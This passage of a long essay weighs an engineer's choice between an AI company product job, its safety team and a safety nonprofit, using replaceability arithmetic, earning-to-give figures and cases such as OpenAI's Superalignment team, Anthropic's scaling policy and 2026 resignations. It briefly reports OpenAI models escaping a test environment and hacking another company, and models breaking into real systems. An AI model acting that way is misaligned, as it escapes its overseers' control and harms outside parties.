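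Poor personal fit has a similar effect. Evaluating a model involves designing tests, checking whether the model could have passed them by chance, and explaining the results to people who may not want to hear them. A very good product engineer may be bad at this or hate it. The formula assumes she is a typical worker in both fields, and the difference between a typical worker and a poor one can outweigh a ninefold advantage in leverage.

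Finally, some work is open only to a company's own staff, such as securing a model that nobody outside has seen. One more outsider adds nothing to that work, however small the outside field is. This is the main reason the formula cannot be used to choose between the safety team and the nonprofit.

### What eleven experts advised

The estimate that one researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field, based on the number of NeurIPS authors in 2021, comes from a survey of people whom 80,000 Hours knew to hold a range of views. Of the 11 who replied, roughly four advised against capabilities work by default, two were broadly in favour and five thought it depended on the job. The group was small and deliberately varied, so it cannot show how common each opinion is, but the experts' reasons are still useful.

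One expert estimated that, if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, one more researcher working for a year would make future AI arrive about an hour and a half sooner. The expert meant this estimate only for individuals, since a large company or funder can change the pace of the whole field. The expert also argued that capabilities and safety are hard to separate. Several kinds of research that now count as safety work once seemed irrelevant to it, and even a pure gain in safety can backfire if it hides evidence of a later danger or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

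Another expert objected that the best researchers and engineers are each responsible for a large share of total progress, far more than 1/6,000. On this view, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up safety and slows down capabilities.

A third problem is deciding who belongs in the 6,000. One expert singled out work on bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, mainly work on training large models more efficiently. Most academic machine learning does not affect these bottlenecks, so many authors at the conference were probably not bringing AGI closer. Leaving them out would make each frontier researcher's share larger, but the industry has grown a great deal since 2021, which makes the share smaller. Product engineers do not usually work on these bottlenecks either, but the expert also counted the investment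 that impressive AI attracts, which their work may help bring in.

Even a small acceleration may do a lot of harm if safety research takes a fixed amount of time. One expert imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that would last only five years after AGI arrived. Those five years would be enough to solve half of the problem, so the other half would need 10 years of work before AGI arrived, and hiring more people later could not make up for starting too late. By this argument, each hour of acceleration does more harm, but one engineer is still responsible for the same number of hours.

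Faster AI leaves less time for safety research, but one person with mixed views thought it might also mean that fewer companies are building AGI when it matters most. Another would accept someone doing capabilities work at a large company if they improved trust between companies, though few product engineers have that kind of influence. This person suggested that a 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would turn on it would be enough, but that a 0.1% reduction might not be.

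Leverage also varies between jobs within a company. One expert was fairly relaxed about junior technical jobs but wary of senior ones that involve raising money or creating excitement about the company's results, because those have a lot of leverage over capabilities and teach few skills that safety work needs. Offer A falls between these, since the engineer would have little control over the pace of AI but the work would help pay for its development.

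### Comparing the product job with the nonprofit

Suppose the engineer rates the good done by a typical worker-year at +10 for the nonprofit and −1 for the product team. These numbers are invented, but the tenfold difference is close to the ninefold one that the headcounts suggest. If hiring her would add 0.4 of a worker at either employer, offer C yields +4 and offer A yields −0.4.

Choosing A over C therefore makes the world worse off by 4.4, and 4 of that is the good she would have done in C. People who argue about whether commercial AI jobs are harmful can easily miss this. Even if she persuaded herself that product engineering was mildly good, worth +1 per worker-year, A would yield only +0.4, which is 3.6 less than C.

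Some changes in the assumptions reverse the ranking and others do not:

| Assumption changed | C yields | A yields | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −0.4 | C |
| A worker-year at A is worth +1 | +4 | +0.4 | C |
| A worker-year at A is worth +12 | +4 | +4.8 | A |
| A worker-year at A is worth +1, and C gains only 0.03 of a worker | +0.3 | +0.4 | A |
| She would do 40% less at C than the next candidate | −1 | −0.4 | A |
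| A worker-year at A is worth −100 | +4 | −40 | C |

When both employers gain the same fraction of a worker, the better offer depends only on whether a worker-year is worth more at A or at C. Replaceability matters when the fractions differ. For example, if fifty equally good people wanted the nonprofit job and the company could not find enough engineers, a mildly beneficial product job could be the better choice.

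Offer A is also better if the engineer would be bad at evaluation. With a 30% chance of adding a worker and a shortfall of 40%, hiring her would leave the nonprofit worse off by a tenth of a worker, a loss of 1. But both jobs would then do harm, and she ought to look for a different one.

Supervision reduces the value of offer C by less than it seems. Suppose training her would take senior staff time worth 4. The nonprofit would have spent that time on the next candidate if it had hired one. There is a 30% chance that it would have hired no one, so the expected loss is 30% of 4, or 1.2, and offer C is still worth 2.8.

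Many people who worry about AI would disagree with the starting figures on the last row of the table. If a worker-year of product engineering does more than 10 units of damage, the harm is larger than the good left undone, and at −100 it is ten times as large. The engineer can choose between A and C without settling this, but it matters if the nonprofit withdraws its offer. Taking the product job would then be a small mistake if its value is −1, but at −100 she should turn it down even if she has nothing else to do.

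The +10 for the nonprofit may be just as wrong. Most evaluations probably don't change what a company does, so their value comes from the few that do. If one year of her work in five led a company to fix something dangerous, and each fix was worth 50, the average year would be worth +10. If it were one year in fifty, the average would be +1, and she could no longer assume that the nonprofit was far better than a mildly beneficial commercial job. She should ask the nonprofit which decisions its past evaluations have changed.

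### What if faster AI is good?

People who want faster AI think product engineering is much better than mildly good. If AI brings the medical advances and better living standards they expect, every year of delay means that people alive today die without them. Many also think the danger is smaller than safety researchers believe. Current models seem to have absorbed a good deal of human morality, and people may be able to use each generation of models to check the next. Someone can favour faster AI and still take catastrophe seriously, for example by refusing to cure ageing if it would make human extinction 40 percentage points more likely.

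In the example, commercial work does more good than safety work if a worker-year of it is worth more than +10. With the headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI, doubling the commercial AI field would have to do more than nine times as much good as doubling the safety field for commercial work to be the better choice. With the illustrative sizes, it would have to do more than 50 times as much.

Optimism about AI usually lowers the value of safety work. An engineer who decides that the danger is a tenth as large as she had thought should reduce her estimate of the value of a worker-year at the nonprofit from +10 to about +1. Offer A then needs a value only slightly above +1 to be the better choice. Telling an optimist that commercial work must exceed +10 is therefore misleading, because only a pessimist would value the safety work that highly.

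Counting lives makes the size of the disagreement easier to see. These figures are also invented, except for the world's population and death rate. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or six million a year. If progress is proportional to the size of the workforce, and 6,000 people work on it, then adding 0.4 of a worker brings that AI forward by about 35 minutes for each year of work, which saves 400 lives.

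The same 35 minutes would no longer be available for making AI safe. If losing a full year of preparation raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by 0.1 percentage points, her share of the expected deaths would be about 530, and offer A would do more harm than good. If it raised the chance by 0.05 points, her share would be about 270, and offer A would do more good than harm. Nobody can measure the effect of losing a year that precisely, so well-informed people can easily disagree about whether product engineering helps or harms. People who also count future generations will tend to favour caution, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a short delay would do them little harm.

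If doubling the safety field for a year would lower the chance of the same catastrophe by 0.1 points, it would save eight million expected lives, or about 7,300 for each of the 1,100 additional workers. The nonprofit would gain 0.4 of a worker, which would save about 2,900 lives. For the product job to save as many, AI would have to prevent about 44 million of the world's 60 million annual deaths, even if speeding it up added no risk. But if doubling the field would lower the chance by only 0.01 points, the nonprofit job would save about 290 lives, and the product job could save more. Even then, she might save more lives by doing useful work that investors neglect.

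## Can safety-minded employees change an AI company?

If the engineer took offer B, she would be helping a company whose products she considers dangerous. The job therefore has to give her something she could not get at the nonprofit, either better research or some say in what the company does.

### How influence from inside could work

Employees can test a model months before its release, while there is still time to retrain it, and can run experiments that need more computing power than a nonprofit can afford. They also learn more about what is going on. A technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between an outside researcher's knowledge and the chief executive's, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* But outsiders with friends in the industry also hear a fair amount. The extra information employees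 get is mainly commercially sensitive, and it is unclear how much of it matters for safety.

Some safety staff write company policy, such as the tests a model must pass before customers can use it. A rule that people agree on when there is little pressure to hurry can restrain managers later, when a rival has launched a better product, unless the managers change the rule.

Safety staff can also influence how their colleagues think about risk. A capabilities researcher who eats lunch every day with someone worried about catastrophe may take that worry more seriously than one who only reads about it. Managers also have a practical reason to listen to safety staff who are hard to replace.

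An employee can also warn people outside the company. She knows things that a critic at a think tank can only guess at. If she objects in writing and her managers overrule her, investigators may later find the record useful.

Safety-minded employees depend on other people to grant them computing power, follow their policies or act on their warnings, and those people usually have commercial reasons not to.

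### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, although he thinks the technology it is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

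He went to work on the document that describes how Claude should behave, though he grants that this may be the wrong problem. If most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, better instructions will not help much. He answers that an obedient model could also cause a disaster, as King Midas's wish did when it turned everything he touched to gold. He adds that much behavior falls between obeying and disobeying, and that good instructions might also stop people from using AI to seize power. He had written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see what his ideas would look like in practice.

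He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in its own models and publish the results, try out safety practices that others might copy, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He judges that these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. But he is wary of any scenario in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. A world without Anthropic seems worse to him, although he notes that the comparison has to account for what its staff would be doing instead.

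Taking the job could still be right even if the company were harmful. Carlsmith says that, to a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm by default. But the good a person's own work does can outweigh that harm. He believes this is true of some safety researchers he knows at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic.

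He grants several other objections without fully answering them. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI, which encourages groupthink and leaves fewer of them for governments and nonprofits. He accepts that he is making this worse. Working there might restrict what he says in public, so before joining he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. Readers might take his move as an endorsement, so he published his disagreements with the company at length.

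Others think people like Carlsmith should concentrate on getting governments to restrain AI development, and do it from outside the AI companies, which will resist. Carlsmith supports restraint but doesn't want to rely on it alone, because someone would have to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. He thinks there may come a point when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

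The only good reason Carlsmith sees for anyone to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might otherwise build it. His defence of Anthropic applies the replacement excuse to a whole company, and it fails to the extent that competition from Anthropic makes its rivals go faster. He acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers have sped up progress in the past.

One reader said the post sounded like a full justification for refusing the job, and suggested that Carlsmith would do more good campaigning for an international treaty. Most readers who voted on that comment disagreed with it, and one replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. Still, the suggestion points to the biggest gap in his case. He says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking about it. The engineer has a definite offer from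 a nonprofit, so the decision depends mostly on how the two jobs compare.

### Ten people at a careless company

Holden Karnofsky wants at least one AI company to be both careful and successful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he listed this as one of four things that would help humanity get through the arrival of advanced AI, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. Such a company can also contribute to the other three. For example, if it shows that a security measure is affordable, competitors will find it harder to tell a regulator that it isn't. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he helps design its scaling policy, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

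Karnofsky also thinks safety work has room for far more people than it once did. It used to suit mainly theorists and policy specialists, but he told Wiblin that there is now probably a way to use almost any skills. This makes offer B more plausible for a product engineer with no research record. However, Karnofsky is describing his own employer's field, and his wife is Anthropic's president.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues that safety staff can be useful even at a careless company. He imagines a rushed developer whose managers do not take misalignment seriously. Ten employees do, but they have a small budget and little influence. Any measure they propose has to be cheap, use little computing power and cause their colleagues hardly any trouble, or somebody will reverse it. Within those limits, they could collect evidence of danger, install simple safeguards and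 do some alignment research.

Shlegeris thinks that ten safety-minded employees could substantially cut the risk from their company. He also wants the larger number of worried people outside to produce research that the ten can use straight away. On this view, the nonprofit and the safety team need each other, because a test that the nonprofit designs is more useful if somebody inside will run it, and the insider gets more done if she doesn't have to invent the test.

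The readers who replied were less hopeful. *Some reasons why the “ten people on the inside” might have massive trouble* lists ways that even measures needing few resources could fail. Managers might stop information from passing between teams, which would keep safety staff from inspecting the risky work. They might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause problems and stop hiring them. If AI systems did most of the research, a tiny inner group could run the project without the ten knowing much about it.

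Shlegeris's argument also applies less to some companies than to others. In the discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, one commenter makes an exception for Anthropic because it already has many people who would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. By the logarithmic rule, one more person adds ten times as much to a team of ten as to a team of a hundred, if the two companies matter equally. But managers at a company with only ten safety staff probably don't listen to them.

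### Why critics think the work does harm

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, which listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Some were in IT support or product engineering, and the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' conduct. He objected more to the safety jobs themselves. He argued that companies use alignment research to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter laws and recruit idealistic engineers who then make the models more powerful.

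Ellen thinks much of this work is close to ceremonial, because a small safety team cannot keep up with a company determined to build ever larger systems for every purpose. In other industries, engineers make a machine safe by first deciding exactly who will use it and for what. Ellen would welcome employees who narrowed the uses of AI in this way, but does not expect the companies' leaders to allow it.

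When someone asked Ellen whether it would be better for less worried or less capable people to fill the jobs, he said he would prefer that to the safety community lending the companies its approval. He compared the choice to a protest, which works because many people turn up. If everyone who cares about safety refused these jobs and explained why, he argued, the public would learn that the people who understand the danger do not trust the companies.

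A group boycott could achieve things that one refusal can't, but it would also remove the ten people in Shlegeris's example. The engineer can decide only for herself. If she refuses while everyone else keeps accepting jobs, she gives up whatever she would have done inside, and the companies keep most of their respectability.

80,000 Hours removed one of the listings, which it thought looked more like capabilities work than it had when first posted. But it rejected Ellen's main claim, saying that technical safety research at these companies was not harmful overall and that working there could be the best step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. It became more cautious about non-safety roles in its 2024 review.

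Another participant defended even ceremonial jobs, arguing that someone who can't change anything today can still follow what the company is doing, talk to the capabilities researchers, and be in place if the internal politics shift. Ellen said the dispute depended on whether such people would ever act. He could believe their presence did good if some of them reported bad practice to the public, but he couldn't see when they would resist if they only kept talking to their colleagues.

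Several promising software engineers have asked one author on the Effective Altruism Forum whether to join a frontier company, and the author always says no. The author credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important research, but expects the companies to use any insight that improves their models and perhaps to forbid employees from taking it elsewhere. The author also thinks a newcomer would make a poor whistleblower, because senior staff see the most important information and some of them already plan to speak out if they see imminent danger. A whistleblower can probably speak out only once, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive work, and they may wait too long because there may never be one obvious moment of danger.

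The author thinks people have already tried to steer AI companies from inside and failed. An employee would have to reach a position of influence without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its commercial interests and survive the backlash.

### What happened when employees tried

#### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Few safety employees have been so senior and had such a clear promise of resources.

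People who spoke to reporters in May 2024 said the team never received anything close to that share. Both leaders left that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In his resignation post, quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that at OpenAI “safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products”. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Soon afterwards, former employees of several AI companies called for whistleblower protections. According to Engadget, they wanted companies to tolerate open criticism, avoid agreements that prevent it, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and promise not to retaliate.

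This is strong evidence that influence from inside can fail. The team did not get something specific that OpenAI had publicly promised, although OpenAI could have argued that three of the four years remained. The effect of the resignations is less clear. OpenAI stopped enforcing exit agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, but it announced this after reporters revealed the terms and before the former employees published their demands. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, so his departure was a greater loss to OpenAI than to the field.

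#### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which committed the company to applying stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pausing if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May.

A few Anthropic employees wrote a document that appears to have changed their own company and two of its competitors. Staff at the nonprofit now called METR had helped to develop the idea, so part of the credit belongs to people with jobs like offer C. The competitors might also have written something similar without Anthropic's example, because the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The effect on Anthropic is easier to trace. In May 2025 the company released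 Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The policy has also become weaker. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic failed to define certain warning tests by the time it had promised, and that it narrowed a rule against theft to exclude employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. He had not studied the changes closely and thought they might be reasonable, but he still took them as a sign of how little one can rely on voluntary policies as competition grows.

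Less than four months after he wrote this, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates the change to February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Safety staff did not necessarily lose an argument over this, because some of them may have thought that pausing alone would give the lead to a more reckless company. Either way, Anthropic dropped the rule when competition made it hard to keep, which is the situation the rule was meant for.

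#### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress across the industry. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

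Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic welcomed the agreement and OpenAI hoped to contribute to the work, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

This should not be read as management giving in to its staff. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several of its other founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and two nonprofits helped to organise the letter. The signers did not have to give anything up. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. That alone gave Altman reason to talk about slowing down.

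The letter may also have helped to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, which is why John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed it. A manager who believes that every rival wants to race has no reason to propose an agreement, and hundreds of signatures from those rivals are some evidence against that belief. But the signers did not agree on much. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic. Two days after the letter appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) still reported that no company could risk slowing down alone.

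#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon trained new models and was not on a safety team. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and he left after four months, before his shares vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He feared it eventually would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

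Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* notes that the researcher did not expect his departure to slow the race by itself. The replaceability formula supports that expectation. If the worked example's figures applied to him, Anthropic would have lost 0.4 of a worker. He hoped to persuade others instead. In the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he was optimistic that American companies could agree to pace themselves, and he urged other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

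*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

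On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published proposals for pacing the industry and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AI Safety Newsletter* that in the following weeks the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, and six AI companies signed a White House accord.

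The resignation probably helped prompt Amodei's proposals, or at least influenced their timing, since he was publicly answering Coxon that week. But Amodei had already signed the July letter. PBS reported that both companies had also paused some evaluations over the summer, after their models got into real computer systems. Nobody can separate Coxon's effect from that of those break-ins, and crediting him with diplomacy between two governments would overstate his influence.

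Another resignation from Anthropic the same year shows how much depended on timing. Mrinank Sharma, who had led its safeguards research, left in February, warning that the world was in peril. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes his complaint that employees face constant pressure “to set aside what matters most”. About a million people saw his post in two days, but no change of policy visibly followed. Fortune doubts that Coxon's argument made the difference, and points to its reach and a more receptive political climate. An engineer who took offer B hoping to resign to great effect one day would be relying on luck.

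Coxon's case also counts against part of the advice to software engineers. He did not need years of seniority, because his warning revealed no secret document and carried weight because of who he was and what he gave up by resigning. Hubinger said something nearly as alarming without resigning, which is encouraging for employees who want to warn the public, though a less tolerant employer might have punished him. Persuading the public does not by itself stop a company, however. Anthropic kept building AI even after Amodei agreed with Coxon in September.

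### Comparing the safety team with the nonprofit

In the worked example, a typical worker-year at the nonprofit does 10 units of good. Suppose that access to the company's models and computing power makes the same work 1.5 times as valuable, so that a worker-year on the safety team does 15. Against this stands the harm, *h*, that a worker-year there does by helping the company. Her research might make the product easier to sell, and her presence might reassure regulators or attract other recruits. If each employer gains 0.4 of a worker by hiring her, then:

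Offer B yields 0.4 × (15 − *h*)

Offer C yields 0.4 × 10 = 4

Offer B is better when *h*, the harm from helping the company, is less than the 5 extra units from access.

The size of *h* depends on how dangerous the engineer thinks the company is. The example first assumed that a worker-year of product engineering does 1 unit of harm. If a safety researcher helps the company no more than a product engineer does, *h* is at most 1, and offer B yields at least 5.6. If product engineering does 100 units of harm, offer B is worse once a safety researcher helps the company more than a twentieth as much as a product engineer would. That much help is easy to imagine, since reinforcement learning from human feedback helped make chatbots marketable.

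This explains much of the dispute between Ellen and 80,000 Hours. They could agree about exactly what safety teams achieve and still disagree about whether to join one, because Ellen thinks anything that strengthens these companies is very harmful. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, so in his view helping it is not obviously harmful.

The multiplier of 1.5 is just as uncertain, because it depends on how often managers act on her work. If access makes her work three times as valuable when they act on it, and they act on half of it, the multiplier is 1.5. If they act on a quarter, it falls to 0.75, and the nonprofit is the better choice even if helping the company does no harm.

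| Access multiplies her work by | Harm from helping the company (*h*) | Company gains | B yields | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 of a worker | 5.6 | B |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.4 of a worker | 2.8 | C |
| 3 | 8 | 0.4 of a worker | 8.8 | B |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 of a worker | 3 | C |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 of a worker | 3 | C |

Offer C yields 4 in every row. The last row could describe a famous company with a large safety team and many good applicants, where one more person changes little. A company with few safety staff might gain more from hiring her, but it might also be more dangerous to help and less willing to listen.

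The promises Amodei and Altman made in September could also change the comparison. If outside evaluators do get to work inside the companies, the nonprofit could offer much of the same access, and the multiplier would move towards 1. Offer B would then have little advantage, whatever the harm. OpenAI's promise of computing power is a reason to wait and see whether the evaluators get in.

The engineer can find out some of this before she decides by asking current and former members of the safety team what they requested in the past year and did not get, and which releases their findings delayed or changed. If nobody can name such a release, the figure of 1.5 is probably too high.

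## Can the pay or the experience justify the job?

In the worked example, the product job does slightly more harm than good, at −0.4 a year compared with +4 for the nonprofit job. The engineer could accept those figures and still defend taking the product job. It pays $300,000 a year more, and she could donate the difference. It might also teach her things that make her more useful in safety work later.

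### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the pay. A lawyer who pays the wages of two extra nurses may do more for patients than if she became a nurse herself. MacAskill's petrochemical engineer and the finance worker who gives $50,000 a year to prevent malaria follow the same plan. The plan is stranger at an AI company, because the donor would be paying other people to reduce a danger that her own work increases.

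AI companies pay enough that the money could justify the job. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's personnel costs, including salaries and shares, above $100,000 per employee per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, its outstanding stock options and awards covered shares worth $232.5 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. That is almost $44 million per employee.

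A new engineer is unlikely to make anything like $44 million. At least four in five of Anthropic's 5,300 employees joined after the end of 2024, and those who came early probably hold most of the wealth. The outstanding options let staff buy shares at an average of $2.91, but someone who joins now will get shares at close to today's price and make a large profit only if the price rises much further.

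### What employees have promised to give

Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add another $53 billion. Within days the price fell below $88, which cut the combined value to about $70 billion.

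Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the first sale. But the company describes these promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and nobody has settled when the money will go out or who will get it.

Charities have so far received much less than these totals suggest. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some will then put them into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. One of the few firm totals for money already given is small and political. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had donated $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away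 billions. Where will it go?*

There is some reason to doubt that people who get rich from AI will give most of their wealth away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have managed to do so, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Adam Nash, who runs a company that manages donor-advised funds, says that people working in AI are already giving. He has an interest in saying this, because his company is a partner in Anthropic's programme.

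### When would a donation beat doing the work?

Suppose the engineer takes offer A and donates $200,000 a year, enough to pay for one more post at the nonprofit. She would keep $300,000 before tax, which is $100,000 more than the nonprofit would pay her.

Let *p* be the chance that the post was empty because the nonprofit lacked money, and not because it lacked good candidates. If money was the obstacle, her gift adds a whole worker, worth +10 a year. If candidates were the obstacle, assume that the gift achieves nothing. Then:

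Offer A yields −0.4 + 10*p*

Offer C yields 4

The two are equal when *p* is 0.44. A gift can do more than her own work because it creates a new post, whereas she would partly displace another candidate by taking offer C.

Different assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| What she gives each year | Posts it would pay for | A equals C when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 | 0.44 |
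| $200,000, but a post costs $300,000 with overheads | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| $300,000, so that she lives on the nonprofit's salary | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| $200,000 in shares, which the company doubles | 2 | 0.22 |
| $200,000 in shares, which the company quadruples | 4 | 0.11 |
| $200,000, and a worker-year at A is worth −100 | 1 | Never |

The company's match makes the donation case much stronger than it would be in most well-paid jobs. But as a newcomer she would get the lower matching rate, and she would have to wait until she owned some shares. *p* would also fall as donations grew, because a nonprofit that can't find one good candidate won't be able to fill four positions.

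The last row applies to people who think frontier AI is very dangerous. Offer A then yields −40 before donations, so she would have to fund 4.4 posts a year to do as much good as she would at the nonprofit, even if those posts lacked nothing but money. Earning to give at an AI company therefore suits someone who thinks the work is only mildly harmful and that safety organisations badly need money, and few people who worry about AI are likely to believe both.

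The formula also overstates the value of the donation. If the engineer joins the nonprofit herself, the safety field gains someone who would otherwise have been building products, but if she funds a post, the nonprofit may fill it with someone from another safety organisation. If half of such recruits would otherwise have done equally good safety work, the donation is worth only 5*p*, and *p* would have to be 0.88.

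She also has to keep giving once she has the money. If there is only a 50% chance that she does, the break-even point is again 0.88. A public pledge might help, but the Giving What We Can pledge, which several of Anthropic's leaders have signed, is not legally binding.

Even a very high *p* would not favour offer A, the product job, over offer B, the job on the company's safety team. Both pay $500,000, so she could donate the same amount from either. As long as a safety researcher helps the company no more than a product engineer does, B is the better choice. The pay can therefore justify A only if she cannot have B or would be bad at it.

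### Do safety organisations lack money or people?

The evidence on *p* is mixed. Coefficient Giving thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that *p* is low. But Transformer reports that the same funder published an appeal in October 2025 titled "AI safety and security need more funders". The funder admitted that it supplied a large share of the money and asked others to correct its blind spots.

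Both statements can be true. An organisation that Coefficient Giving likes can probably get money for another post, so its *p* is low. One that Coefficient Giving has turned down may have good candidates but no money to pay them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, says Coefficient Giving refused to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Whatever the reason, a donor who agrees with PauseAI could expect her $200,000 to matter more at PauseAI US than at a well-known evaluator.

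Senior staff may be scarcer than either money or applicants, and a nonprofit with nobody to supervise a newcomer cannot use another salary.

Some nonprofits would refuse her money. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has been stricter and has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from AI companies. If the nonprofit in the example had a strict policy, the engineer could work there but could not fund someone else's job there.

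Donations from Anthropic's employees may soon make hers less useful. Suppose a tenth of the $23 billion they have pledged goes to AI safety over five years. That would add $460 million a year, about a quarter of what the major funders expect to give in 2026, and the company's match could more than triple that amount. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you support, your donations do more good before it arrives. Someone who takes offer A now could give from her salary at once, but she wouldn't own most of her shares until after the other employees had started giving.

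The money that employees plan to give away might not arrive. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits lost grants they had counted on from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, so its employees' gifts are safer than his were, but they still depend on the company's share price.

The engineer can estimate *p* better by asking the nonprofit whether, in the past year, it rejected anyone it would have hired with another $200,000. If it did, and that person is still looking for work, *p* is close to one.

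### What would the experience be worth?

Career capital is the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person do more later. 80,000 Hours thinks that frontier AI companies are among the best places to build it, and that early in a career, building it can matter more than the good a person does directly.

Employees of an AI company can learn things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as how the company trains and releases a very large model, which problems its engineers cannot fix, and who can actually delay a launch. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought that the value of the skills junior staff gain probably outweighs the harm of their work, even if advancing AI is fairly harmful overall. Another advised people to avoid work on removing the main obstacles to more powerful AI, however much they would learn, unless the work has a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards.

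A product engineer would learn less of this than a researcher who trains models. She would become good at building products for customers, which an evaluator may not need. The nonprofit would teach her to evaluate models, which is the work she says she wants to do later. The expert who recommended junior jobs was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend time both inside and outside AI companies. That advice favours working on the company's safety team and at the nonprofit, in either order, over product engineering.

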